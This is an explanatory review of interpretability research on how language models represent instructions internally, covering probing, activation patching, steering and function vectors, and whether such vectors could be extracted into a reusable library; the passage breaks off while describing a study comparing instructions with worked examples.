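# How language models represent instructions internally, and whether those representations can be extracted and reused as a library

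## What does it mean for a language model to represent an instruction?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software around it picks one, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. People often add a requirement about the form of the answer to their request. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding "ensuring the output is valid JSON" to the request "List some facts about Lionel Messi". JSON is a notation of braces and quotation marks that other programs can parse.

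Both prompts require the same facts about the same footballer, but only the longer one requires an opening brace. The model's weights, which were fixed in training, are identical in both runs, so the brace must result from a difference in the activations, the numbers the model computes during each run. Interpretability researchers have tried to isolate the part of the activations that represents the instruction to use JSON, record it as a list of numbers (a vector), and add it to runs whose prompts don't mention JSON. If this worked reliably, developers could keep a library of such vectors and switch them on as needed.

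### From the prompt to the first brace

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. That list is the starting value of the residual stream, the running activation at one token position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers (16 of them in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights), and every layer adds to it twice. First its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, each head weighing the positions in its own way. Then a small network, the MLP, transforms what has arrived at the position. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, write this out in full; without the normalisation steps it comes to

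$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} x_j^{l}, \qquad x_i^{l+1} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $a_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $W^{l,h}$ determines what the head copies from that position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

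The first token of the answer depends on the residual stream at a single position, the last one in the prompt. For that token to be a brace, attention heads must have carried information about JSON to that position before the final matrix computes its scores. When the model produces a later token, such as the fortieth, its heads can copy from the words "valid JSON" again, from the end of the prompt, or from the brace already in the answer. So the instruction isn't necessarily stored in one place, like a setting in a configuration file.

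### What counts as an instruction

Stolfo and colleagues define an instruction as a self-contained, modular constraint on a particular aspect of the output, which a user can add to many different base queries. The base query is the request without the constraint, such as a request for facts about Messi. Their examples of instructions constrain format ("Provide the answer in JSON format"), length ("Answer using at most three sentences") and the presence or absence of particular words. This definition is narrower than "instruction following", which sometimes means the ability to respond to any request.

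A task instruction such as "give the capital" differs from a constraint such as "answer in JSON" because it determines what the answer is about. Bigoulaeva and colleagues study task instructions, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." Without that sentence, the prompt is just an adjective and requests nothing, whereas a question with its demand for JSON removed is still a complete question. A model that gives a wrong antonym may have identified the task but failed to produce the right word, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues separately score whether answers are of the right type, correct or not. This problem mostly disappears with a constraint like JSON, because complying takes little knowledge of the subject. Evidence about tasks is still relevant to constraints, but it doesn't automatically apply to them.

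Constraints of this sort are also easy to check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that uses 25 types of instruction a program can check. Each prompt contains one or more of these instructions, in varied phrasings, and roughly two thirds of the types have a blank for a number, a word or a phrase. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it also checks altered copies, with the asterisks of bold type removed or the first or last line cut off, and accepts the response if any version passes. The loose score therefore accepts a correct answer that begins with "Sure, here it is:", but it also accepts some responses that broke a word limit.

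IFEval dates from 2023, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a harder successor, IFBench, with 58 types of constraint. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that a program that checks a model's output can detect compliance only if it shows in that output, which limits both benchmarks. They can't test an instruction such as "read each file individually", because following it leaves no trace in the output. Partly for this reason, most of what researchers know about instruction representations is about surface constraints.

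### Concepts as directions

The hope of isolating "JSON" as a vector rests on the linear representation hypothesis. An activation of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and the hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates it with a "furriness" direction: the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives one possible formal version, in which the activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept:

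$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

For the Messi prompts, this would mean that the activation with the instruction is roughly the activation without it plus a vector for JSON, and that the same vector appears when the question is about volcanoes. Subtracting the activation without the instruction from the activation with it would then isolate that vector. The instruction vector is the average of these differences over many queries.

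Saying that an instruction adds a constant offset to a model's activations is a stronger claim than saying that a linear classifier can detect it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they treat as the same representation. Suppose the demand for JSON shifts the activation one way for factual questions and a rather different way for poems. A linear classifier might still separate all prompts with the demand from all prompts without it, but the average of the two shifts might suit neither kind of query.

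The best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best one for producing it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compares several ways of finding a direction. One takes the difference between the mean activations of two classes, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Another multiplies that difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the within-class covariance, which gives less weight to directions where activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. This correction helps a classifier, but adding the corrected vector to the model's activations may not reproduce the instruction's effect.

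### Four senses of "represents"

Whether a model represents an instruction depends on how much one asks of the word. Four claims are worth keeping apart, and each asks for more than the one before:

- The instruction is *readable*: a simple classifier can tell from the activations that it is in force.
- The representation is *causal*: changing those activations changes whether the model complies.
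- It is *stable*: it stays the same when the wording of the instruction or the base query changes.
- It is *portable*: it produces compliance in a prompt that lacks the instruction.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found similar disagreements across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest usage they describe, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter usages require that the information be in a usable format, or that the system actually use it. Readability matches the usable-format requirement, because researchers commonly use a classifier that can draw only flat boundaries to approximate what the next stage of a network could extract. Signals in the retina contain an object's identity, but not in a usable format, because a simple classifier could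 recover it only after much further processing.

The classifier in such tests is called a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear form as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation and $W$ and $b$ are trained to predict some property $y$. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports such a test on instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models, using the same questions with and without a 15-token instruction to think step by step. The models' representations of the same question were distinct when the instruction was added.

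We should expect a probe to distinguish between instructions, because a model's activations are a function of the prompt and the prompts differ. *How Language Models Choose Sides* similarly argues that a model that can resolve a conflict between instructions either way must encode the outcome somewhere, so an accurate probe is the expected result. The study, which uses Llama-3.1-8B, compares its probe with a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt. The best probe scored 0.97, 17 points above that classifier. This gain is more informative than the probe's margin over chance, and it is much smaller.

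#### Why readable does not imply causal

Researchers train a probe separately, after the model has been trained, so it can detect information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the instruction shifts the activation by a vector $\delta$. A probe with weights $w$ can detect the shift whenever $w \cdot \delta$ is not zero. A later component of the model with input weights $v$ responds to the shift only through $v \cdot \delta$. If $v \cdot \delta$ is zero for every later component, the probe can be perfectly accurate even though the shift has no effect on the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions that such information could be "left over" from earlier processing.

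Experiments support this argument. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which researchers trained probes for properties such as parts of speech, then removed the directions the probes had found from the model's activations. Even when a probe was highly accurate, the removal did not always reduce the model's performance much. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of learned features, to rank features separately by their importance to a probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Deleting features that ranked highly on both counts flipped the output far more often than deleting the same number of features that were important only to the probe.

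Testing for causality requires an intervention. One of the two main kinds is activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, and writes it over the corresponding activation in a run on another prompt. If the output changes in line with the first prompt, the saved activation carries information that affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied both probing and swaps of this kind to a model that judges logical relations between sentences, and the swaps identified far fewer locations than the probes did.

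The other intervention is steering, which usually means adding a vector while the model runs, without changing its weights. Subramani (2026) recounts in *Harnessing the Latent Space* how he and his colleagues coined the term "steering vector" in 2022 and used differences between positive and negative vectors to flip the sentiment of sentences in GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights. Weak steering toward negative sentiment left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged. Stronger steering produced "the taste is bitter and bitter", and the strongest produced "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

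If steering a model with a vector makes it produce JSON, that does not by itself show that the model uses that vector when it reads the word "JSON". In 2019, working on an older type of network, Subramani and colleagues optimised vectors to make the network produce a chosen sequence of tokens. This succeeded almost perfectly even for random sequences of up to 28 tokens, which the network had surely never represented before. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter criterion, from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, that the system must itself use the information to perform the task. Instruction vectors come from the model's own activations, so they are less exposed to this objection than vectors optimised for a result, though not immune to it.

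Instructions also show the gap between what can be read from a model's activations and what affects its behavior. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 rephrasings of each task instruction and recorded the activations at the instruction's last token. In OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, a linear probe identified the task more than 98% of the time, both in base models, which had only been pretrained, and in versions with post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. But after tracing the 1B models, they concluded that only instruction tuning enables these activations to select which later attention heads process the query. Patching the base models' activations also had effects. On this account, post-training changed how the model uses a distinction it could already make.

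#### Stable and portable

A representation can causally affect a model's behavior and still apply only to some types of instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction, rather than whether an instruction was present. On unseen tasks, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing gives 0.5.) On unseen types of instruction, they fell to near chance, so the direction they found did not capture a general tendency to follow instructions. The direction was also sensitive to how the prompt was phrased.

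The evidence is better for individual instructions, though it varies between them. Stolfo and colleagues compared Phi-3 Mini's activations at the last token of different prompts, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point the same way. For the instruction to answer in Urdu, prompts with the same instruction but different queries were more similar than prompts with the same query but different instructions. For the instruction to wrap the answer in quotation marks, prompts with different queries were more similar when they shared the instruction than when they didn't include it. Stolfo and colleagues took this to mean that the activations only partially captured the instruction.

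Portability is a further requirement, because a vector may help only while the written instruction is still in the prompt. For example, a vector could make attention heads copy more strongly from the words "valid JSON". It would be causal and might be stable across queries, but it would have no effect in a prompt without those words. To rule this out, an experiment has to remove the instruction text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues replaced the instruction with a meaningless filler token and patched in activations from the end of the real instruction. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking, most of all when they patched multiple layers at once.

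### What a library would require

Even a portable vector is only one good entry in a library, and the library competes with written instructions, which already work rather well. "Answer in JSON" takes a few tokens, and a developer can paste it into a prompt for almost any model.

A library entry should work without the written instruction, and about as often as the sentence it replaces. It should also let the user change details such as a number or a forbidden word. "At most three sentences" and "at most five sentences" are the same instruction with different numbers, so they shouldn't need separate vectors. Stolfo and colleagues had this problem with the instruction to end a response with an exact phrase. Their vector averages over many phrases, so it probably loses the one the user asked for.

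Users also combine instructions, such as asking for a response that is lowercase, brief and free of a certain word, so the library's entries must work together without cancelling or distorting one another. They must also do little harm to the answer. A response to a question about Messi fails if it is valid JSON but no longer says anything true about him. Stolfo and colleagues saw some steered outputs repeat themselves or turn into nonsense.

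The last requirement is that entries still work when the model is replaced. A vector is a list of coordinates in one network's activation space, and a new network may have a different number of coordinates and will in general assign them differently. Developers replace models often. If they had to extract the collection again for each release, it would be closer to a procedure than to a library, and its value would depend on how much work that procedure takes and how reliable it is.

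## Where and when does the model form the representation?

To copy an instruction out of a model, a researcher must choose a token position and a layer. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls this choice "still somewhat controversial". According to its survey, most researchers pick from a small set of layers or components and judge the result mainly by whether it steers the model.

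Where to look for the representation depends on when the model forms it. With the prompt "Given an adjective, state its antonym. Hot", the model may compute a compact representation of the task by the full stop, before it processes "Hot". Or it may not compute one until it needs the answer, when attention heads at the last position draw on the instruction and the adjective together. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the first eager processing and the second just-in-time processing.

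Eager processing, in which the model forms the representation as it reads the instruction, would suit a library. Each token position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the full stop after the instruction can't depend on the query that follows. At the end of the prompt, the activations mix information about the instruction and the query, and a researcher has to average over many queries to separate them.

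### Moving the end of an instruction into another prompt

In July 2026, Bigoulaeva and colleagues published a test of the eager hypothesis using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each size comes in three versions: a base model, the base model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the SFT model after further training with DPO, a form of preference optimisation. Any difference between versions of the same size must therefore come from post-training.

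The researchers wrote two pairs of task instructions, and both instructions in a pair apply to the same queries. One pair asks for either the comparative or the antonym of an adjective, and the other asks either for an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. The query alone doesn't determine the answer, because the correct answer for "hot" is "hotter" under one instruction and "cold" under the other. Four more tasks, including counting objects and spotting sarcasm, come from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests.

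The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and save the end-of-instruction activations, the residual stream at the instruction's last token, from every layer.
2. Run it on the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and note where the correct answer ranks among all the tokens in the vocabulary.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the filler token's activation at one or more layers with the saved one.
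4. Compare the ranks.

The measure is the change in reciprocal rank:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{r_{\text{patched}}} - \frac{1}{r_{\text{filler}}}$$

Reciprocal rank is 1 for the model's top choice, 0.5 for its second and 0.01 for its hundredth. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also recorded the answer's raw score, or logit, but relied mainly on rank because a very large activation can raise the scores of all tokens at once. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the 1B base model, every one- or two-layer patch for the antonym task lowered the answer's raw score by more than 5 points, yet some raised its reciprocal rank by up to 0.16, so the scores of competing tokens must have fallen further.

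Patching helped, and the gains clustered at particular layers. The largest two-layer gain in the 1B models was 0.17, for the base model on the flying question. In the 7B models, the gain reached 0.13 on the comparative task but never exceeded 0.02 on the colour task. On two of the BIG-Bench tasks, counting objects and recognising an implied yes or no, the gain was at most 0.01 at either model size.

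The gain would be 0.17 if the answer moved from far down the list to first place for 17 queries in 100 and did not move for the rest. So the claim by Bigoulaeva and colleagues that the last token holds "sufficient instruction information" seems overstated. Some of the instruction is available before the query in a form that later computation can use, but for most tasks the patch is much less effective than the sentence it is meant to replace.

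The experiment also doesn't show how much the model depends on the full stop in an ordinary run, when the instruction is present and attention heads can copy directly from the word "antonym". Testing whether the full stop is necessary would require blocking it while leaving the other words in place.

### Two layers at once

Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched single layers, pairs and triples. They report that pairs do more than the sum of their parts, a property they call superadditivity:

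$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \ge f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Here $f$ is the effect of a patch, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the saved activations from two layers. If the layers contributed independently, the two sides would be equal. The results in the study's appendix, which lists the ten strongest patches for each model and task, are more mixed. The gains in reciprocal rank below come from those lists, with layers numbered from 0. "At most" marks a single-layer patch that was too weak to make the list.

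| Model | Task | Layers | First alone | Second alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | Can it fly? | 4 and 8 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 7B SFT | Can it fly? | 0 and 13 | 0.02 | at most 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1B base | Colour | 6 and 7 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1B DPO | Antonym | 0 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 7B DPO | Comparative | 8 and 9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

For the flying question, the effect is clear at both sizes. In the other three rows, the pair's effect is smaller than the two layers' separate effects added together, and in two of those rows the pair does no better than one layer alone. This is partly expected, because neighbouring layers hold much the same information. There is good evidence that superadditive pairs exist, but not for the study's stronger claim that the inequality holds significantly for all models and tasks.

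The t-test behind that statement also has a problem. For each of 100 queries, the researchers recorded whether the inequality held (1) or not (0). The mean should be compared with 0.5, but the published t-values range from −985 to minus infinity, which is far too extreme for such data. These values are consistent with a comparison with 50, perhaps because someone confused fractions with percentages. If so, the t-values imply that the inequality held for 57 of the 100 queries for layers 4 and 8 in the 1B base model. It held for only 39 for layers 3 and 7 in the 1B SFT model, the best pair for the same question. The average could still favour that pair if a few answers rose a lot, but this is much weaker evidence than p-values around $10^{-200}$ suggest.

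### How readable information can act non-linearly

Linear probes identified the task with near-perfect accuracy from a weighted sum of these same activations. Superadditivity seems at first to contradict that result, because it means the task's effect does not add up in the same way.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose layer 4 writes a number $a$ at the end of the instruction and layer 8 writes a number $b$. Both are 1 if the task is "antonym" and 0 otherwise. A probe that reads either number identifies the task perfectly. Now suppose that a neuron in a later layer computes

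$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

and raises the score of "cold" by ten times the result. With the filler token, $a$ and $b$ are both 0 and the neuron's output is 0. Patching only $a$ gives $\max(0, 0) = 0$, and so does patching only $b$. Patching both gives 1, and the score of "cold" rises by 10. A researcher who tested one layer at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Linear readability describes how a model stores information, while superadditivity depends on what later layers compute from it, so neither rules out the other. The same gap is a warning for anyone who adds up the vectors of several instructions and expects their effects to add up too.

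Besides non-linear neurons, the cause could also be reciprocal rank, which is itself a non-linear measure. Suppose two patches have additive effects on the answer's score, each adding 2 points alone and both adding 4 together. If 2 points move the answer from 1,000th place to 50th and 4 points move it to first, the gains in reciprocal rank are 0.019 for each patch alone and 0.999 for the pair. Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that they see the same pattern in the raw scores, which would answer this objection, but the raw-score tables contain exceptions too. For the flying question in the 7B DPO model, patching layers 0 and 1 separately raised the answer's score by 4.05 and 3.44, but patching them together raised it by only 4.41.

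Timing may also contribute. In a normal run, the instruction's last token keeps gathering information from the earlier words over several layers, and the query's tokens read from it during those layers. If we patch only layer 4, the position has no instruction words to gather from in later layers. If we patch only layer 8, the query's tokens have already read from a filler for several layers. Patching both layers addresses both problems, so the gain could exceed the sum of the two separate gains even if no single neuron depends on both signals.

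Whatever the cause, for some tasks a library entry taken from the end of the instruction would have to consist of activations for several layers. For the flying question in the 1B base model, the best combination of three layers (5, 8 and 10) reached 0.22.

### Tracing which heads carry the task

These activations have an effect, but that doesn't show how the rest of the model uses them. To find out, researchers usually switch off or patch components one by one and use the results to build a circuit, a map of the parts that matter. Testing components one by one underestimates those that have an effect only in combination. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore developed a method that breaks down the computation the model has already done, without changing anything in the model.

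Part of that computation is hard to take apart because of the MLPs, which are non-linear. In a simple MLP, a first matrix $W_1$ produces a list of numbers, a function sets the negative ones to zero, and a second matrix $W_2$ transforms what remains. Once the model has run on a particular prompt, we know which numbers were set to zero. Write $D$ for a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each number that survived and a 0 for each that did not. For that prompt, and for inputs close enough to it, the MLP is then just a product of matrices:

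$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\, D\, W_1\, x$$

The normalisation steps can be treated similarly, and the attention weights are known from the run. The remaining operations are multiplication and addition, so the final scores split into a sum over paths. Each path starts at one input token, moves through the layers, sometimes moves to a later position through an attention head, and ends at the last position. The paths add up exactly even where the components interact, because the interactions are inside $D$. The weakness of the method is that it takes $D$ as given, although the instruction helps determine which numbers survive in $D$. It can therefore show which paths carried the task, but not how the instruction made those paths available.

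The number of paths grows too fast to follow them all, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues followed each head only to the position it attended to most. They kept a path if, on its own, it placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. They repeated the analysis on smaller samples with the top two and top three positions per head.

The instruction's last token started the most paths, even though, other things being equal, earlier tokens should start more because they have more later positions to move to. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction is "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most of the successful paths began at the first full stop, where the task is fully stated and only the answer format is missing. This is probably the best evidence for eager processing, since the model seems to summarize the task as soon as it can. It also complicates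 extraction, because a researcher who always copies from the final token would miss the better position.

### Do the activations select a circuit?

The researchers then counted how often each head took part in the paths from the instruction's last token, and compared the antonym and comparative tasks. They measured overlap as the number of heads active for both tasks divided by the number active for either. In the 1B SFT model, the overlap was 0.95 in layers 0 to 2 and 0.33 in layers 6 to 9. They conclude that early layers use nearly the same heads to build a representation of any instruction, and that the representation then selects which heads process the query. They call the end-of-instruction activations "circuit selectors" and attribute this selection to instruction tuning.

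The contrast between early and middle layers shrinks when the analysis counts more attention links per head. With two links per head, the SFT model's overlap in layers 6 to 9 rises from 0.33 to 0.67. The DPO model's overlap rises from 0.29 to 0.70, and is 0.68 with three links. The base model's overlap rises from 0.50 to 0.93, then to 1.00 with three links, which means the two tasks use exactly the same heads in those layers.

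This partly supports the claim about instruction tuning, because with two or three links per head, the post-trained models separate the two tasks in the middle layers and the base model hardly does. But in layers 10 to 15, with two links, the base model separates them more than the post-trained models do, with an overlap of 0.58 compared with 0.75 and 0.83. The base model seems to make some of the same distinction in later layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only instruction tuning makes selection possible.

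A more basic problem is that "select" is a causal claim, while the path tracing only shows that different instructions go with different heads. Any two prompts that lead to different answers might show some such difference. A direct test would put the antonym activations into a run with the comparative instruction and check whether the later heads switch. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not report such a test. They traced paths only in 1B models, with short, simple instructions that always came before the query. They note that larger models may show more elaborate patterns and that real prompts often mix instruction and query. So far, circuit selection is little more than a reasonable hypothesis about two tasks in a small model.

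### Representations that appear just before the answer

A year earlier, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They used larger models, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion, but their prompts contained no instructions. The models had to infer the task from demonstrations such as "Q: true A: false", followed by a new query and a final "A:".

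The researchers tested whether a linear classifier could identify the task from the activation at each formatting token in the prompt. They also tested whether patching that activation into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations made the model perform the task. For the patching test, they searched for the best layer for each kind of token and counted only exactly correct answers.

Once the prompt contained at least one full example, the classifier identified the task almost perfectly from each formatting token. But transfer worked almost only from the colon just before the answer. Activations from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A" gave nearly zero accuracy on most tasks, even after many examples. Li and colleagues distinguish a lasting but "inert" sensitivity to the task from an active representation that the model computes when an answer is due.

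For 12 of 14 simple tasks, the active representation (the vector from the final colon) recovered more of the task as the number of examples grew. The exceptions in Gemma were two counting tasks, such as counting the colours among three words. The models improved on these tasks with 32 examples, but the vector recovered less than half of that accuracy, perhaps because counting requires intermediate steps that no single activation holds.

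The representation could also be short-lived. In one task, the model had to give the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product, so the correct answer to "opponent, iDisk" was "ally, Apple". A vector from the colon produced the first answer but not the second. Most of the information needed for the second answer was at the comma between the answers. Copying the activation at this comma from a prompt with demonstrations to the same comma in a prompt without them gave 46% accuracy on the second answer in the 4B Gemma model and 41% in the 27B model. Copying the colon's activation to that comma instead gave less than 1%.

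### Do the two findings conflict?

These results conflict less than their headlines suggest, and the most obvious reason is that the prompts differ. By the end of an instruction, the model has all the information it will get about the task, so it can represent the task once and reuse the result. A list of demonstrations has no point at which the task is settled, because another example could always change what the task appears to be.

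The experiments also had different thresholds for success. Li and colleagues patched one token at one layer and required the exact answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched up to three layers and counted any rise in rank, and their largest gain was 0.22. A gain of that size could look close to zero under the stricter test. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that patching a single layer will miss the effect of an early token's representation if that effect depends on several layers acting together.

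The two studies still seem to differ in whether the model can use task information from a position before the query. The colon after the last "Q" comes after the information about the task and before the query, like the full stop in the other study. When Li and colleagues patched the activation from this colon into the same position in an empty prompt, the model usually failed to do the task. Patching the same activation onto the final colon instead partly restored the task, though this varied between tasks and models. So some usable information was present before the query, but the model did not reliably use it from that position. With instructions, OLMo-2 does seem to use it. Post-training might explain this difference, since the Gemma models in the main experiments were only pretrained, but the OLMo-2 base models also showed gains from patching.

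One account that fits both sets of results is that the model summarises an instruction where it ends, and heads later copy from that summary to the position where the answer is due, combining it with the query. With demonstrations, most of the summarising happens at the last step. Asking whether the representation forms early or late would then be partly a false choice, because both would be stages of the same process. But this account is pieced together from two studies that used different models, prompts and measures. Nobody appears to have tested both kinds of prompt on the same model with the same measure. Instructions and demonstrations may also rely on different heads, or a model may hold several representations of one task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes a second kind of representation whose heads, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,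 barely overlap with those that produce function vectors.

### Constraints and larger models

Neither study used constraints like "answer in lowercase", which apply to every token of a long response. If a constraint behaves like the antonym task in the two-part prompts, adding its vector once at the start may not be enough, and a library would have to add it again as the response grows. However, Li and colleagues found that the model kept performing some longer tasks after a single patch, especially tasks that repeated one operation, and many constraints are more like those repetitive tasks.

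In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) studied constraints including JSON, word counts and forbidden words. They trained probes on three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to detect whether a response satisfied its constraint. Accuracy stayed near 50% on the tokens between the prompt and the response, then rose to 85–95% during the response. They infer that models monitor constraints while writing and hardly plan for them beforehand.

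This result probably can't support the inference. The responses seem to come from a prepared dataset that pairs each prompt with good and bad answers. For a prompt asking for a four-word sentence, the answers are "The sky is blue." and "I love music." If so, the activations before the response are the same for both answers, and no probe could beat chance there, however much the model had planned. The probe also tests whether a response succeeds rather than whether the model represents the instruction. Heo and colleagues used responses that the models wrote themselves and could predict success better than chance on unseen tasks.

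Some evidence about the depth at which instructions take effect comes from a model larger than OLMo-2 7B. In *Weight Patching*, which studies models up to Llama-2-13B, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) transplanted weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model, one attention head or neuron at a time, and measured whether the base model's activation at a chosen layer then pointed more towards an instruction vector from the fine-tuned model. Their results suggest that components in shallow layers supply the information, heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into text. This broadly agrees with Bigoulaeva and colleagues. However, part of this order comes from the method, because Sun and colleagues treat everything before the chosen layer as supplying the information and everything after it as executing the instruction.

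No one appears to have published a repeat of the end-of-instruction experiments on a model above 7 billion parameters. One obstacle is the computing time and memory they require. Patching one task on data-centre GPUs took about 4 hours in the 1B models and 24 in the 7B models. Tracing paths with three attention links per head took 40 hours for 15 prompts in a 1B model, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not attempt it at 7B because they ran out of memory.

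## Do an instruction and worked examples of the same task produce the same representation?

A developer could extract a library entry for antonyms from a prompt that states the task, such as "Create an opposing term", or from one that only gives worked examples, such as "hot: cold, big: small". If both prompts produce the same representation, the developer can use either, and the entry represents the task itself. Otherwise the entry also stores something about the form of its source prompt, and it may fail in prompts of another form.

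Of the two studies of timing, one used only instructions and the other only demonstrations, so neither can answer this question. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave the same models both kinds of prompt for about 50 tasks. They measured activations only at the last token of each prompt, so they can compare what the model has computed by the time it must answer, but can't tell when the representation forms.

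### Task vectors and function vectors

Their method comes from research on demonstrations. In October 2023, two groups independently reported that a single vector could replace a list of examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) described the model's answer as a function $f(x, \theta(S))$, where $x$ is the query and $\theta(S)$ is a "task vector" that the model computes from the examples $S$. Researchers typically collect such a vector by averaging the residual stream at the arrows in prompts like "hot → cold, big → small" (*Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning*, 2025).

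The other group, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began in a similar way. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and added the average to prompts without examples. At layer 12 this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then built a more effective vector from only those attention heads that carry the task:

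1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of task $t$, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $a$ $\bar a^{\,t}$.
2. Make an uninformative prompt $\tilde p$ by shuffling the answers among the examples ("hot: small, big: cold"), so that the model can't easily infer the task.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$, but replace the output of one head with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ is that head's causal indirect effect:

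$$\mathrm{CIE}(a \mid \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

4. Average this effect over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages as the set $\mathcal{A}$. Todd and colleagues kept 10 heads in GPT-J and 20 in Llama 2 7B.
5. Sum the averages of those heads to get the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is the same for every task, so the function vectors for antonyms and capital cities come from the same heads and differ only in what those heads output.

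Adding the function vector about a third of the way through GPT-J's layers raised its accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary text. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave an antonym in 55% of cases with the vector, compared with 1.5% without it.

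Function-vector heads seem to matter in normal runs too. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models and found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Step 2 doesn't work for instructions, because a sentence has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with text of about the same length and about the same probability according to the model. For "Create an opposing term" they used three kinds of replacement:

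- tokens sampled from the model, such as "Success bearings line example";
- passages from Wikipedia, such as "In normal gas exchange";
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Change to past state".

The choice of replacement text affects what the method can find. An instruction to change a verb's tense still implies a task, so a head that compensates for this replacement should carry information about antonyms in particular. A passage from Wikipedia doesn't imply any task, so a head could score well by indicating that an answer to some question should follow. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three kinds of replacement. They report that the top heads were broadly similar, although one kind gave a somewhat different set from the other two.

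The researchers got the instructions by showing worked examples to Llama-3.1-405B and asking it to write prompts for a much smaller model. For each task, they kept the five instructions with which the tested model did best. The tasks were simple, such as giving a country's capital, forming a plural or picking the fruit from a list. The tested models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo-2 families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. In every model, the researchers used the top 20 heads and added the vector after about a third of the layers.

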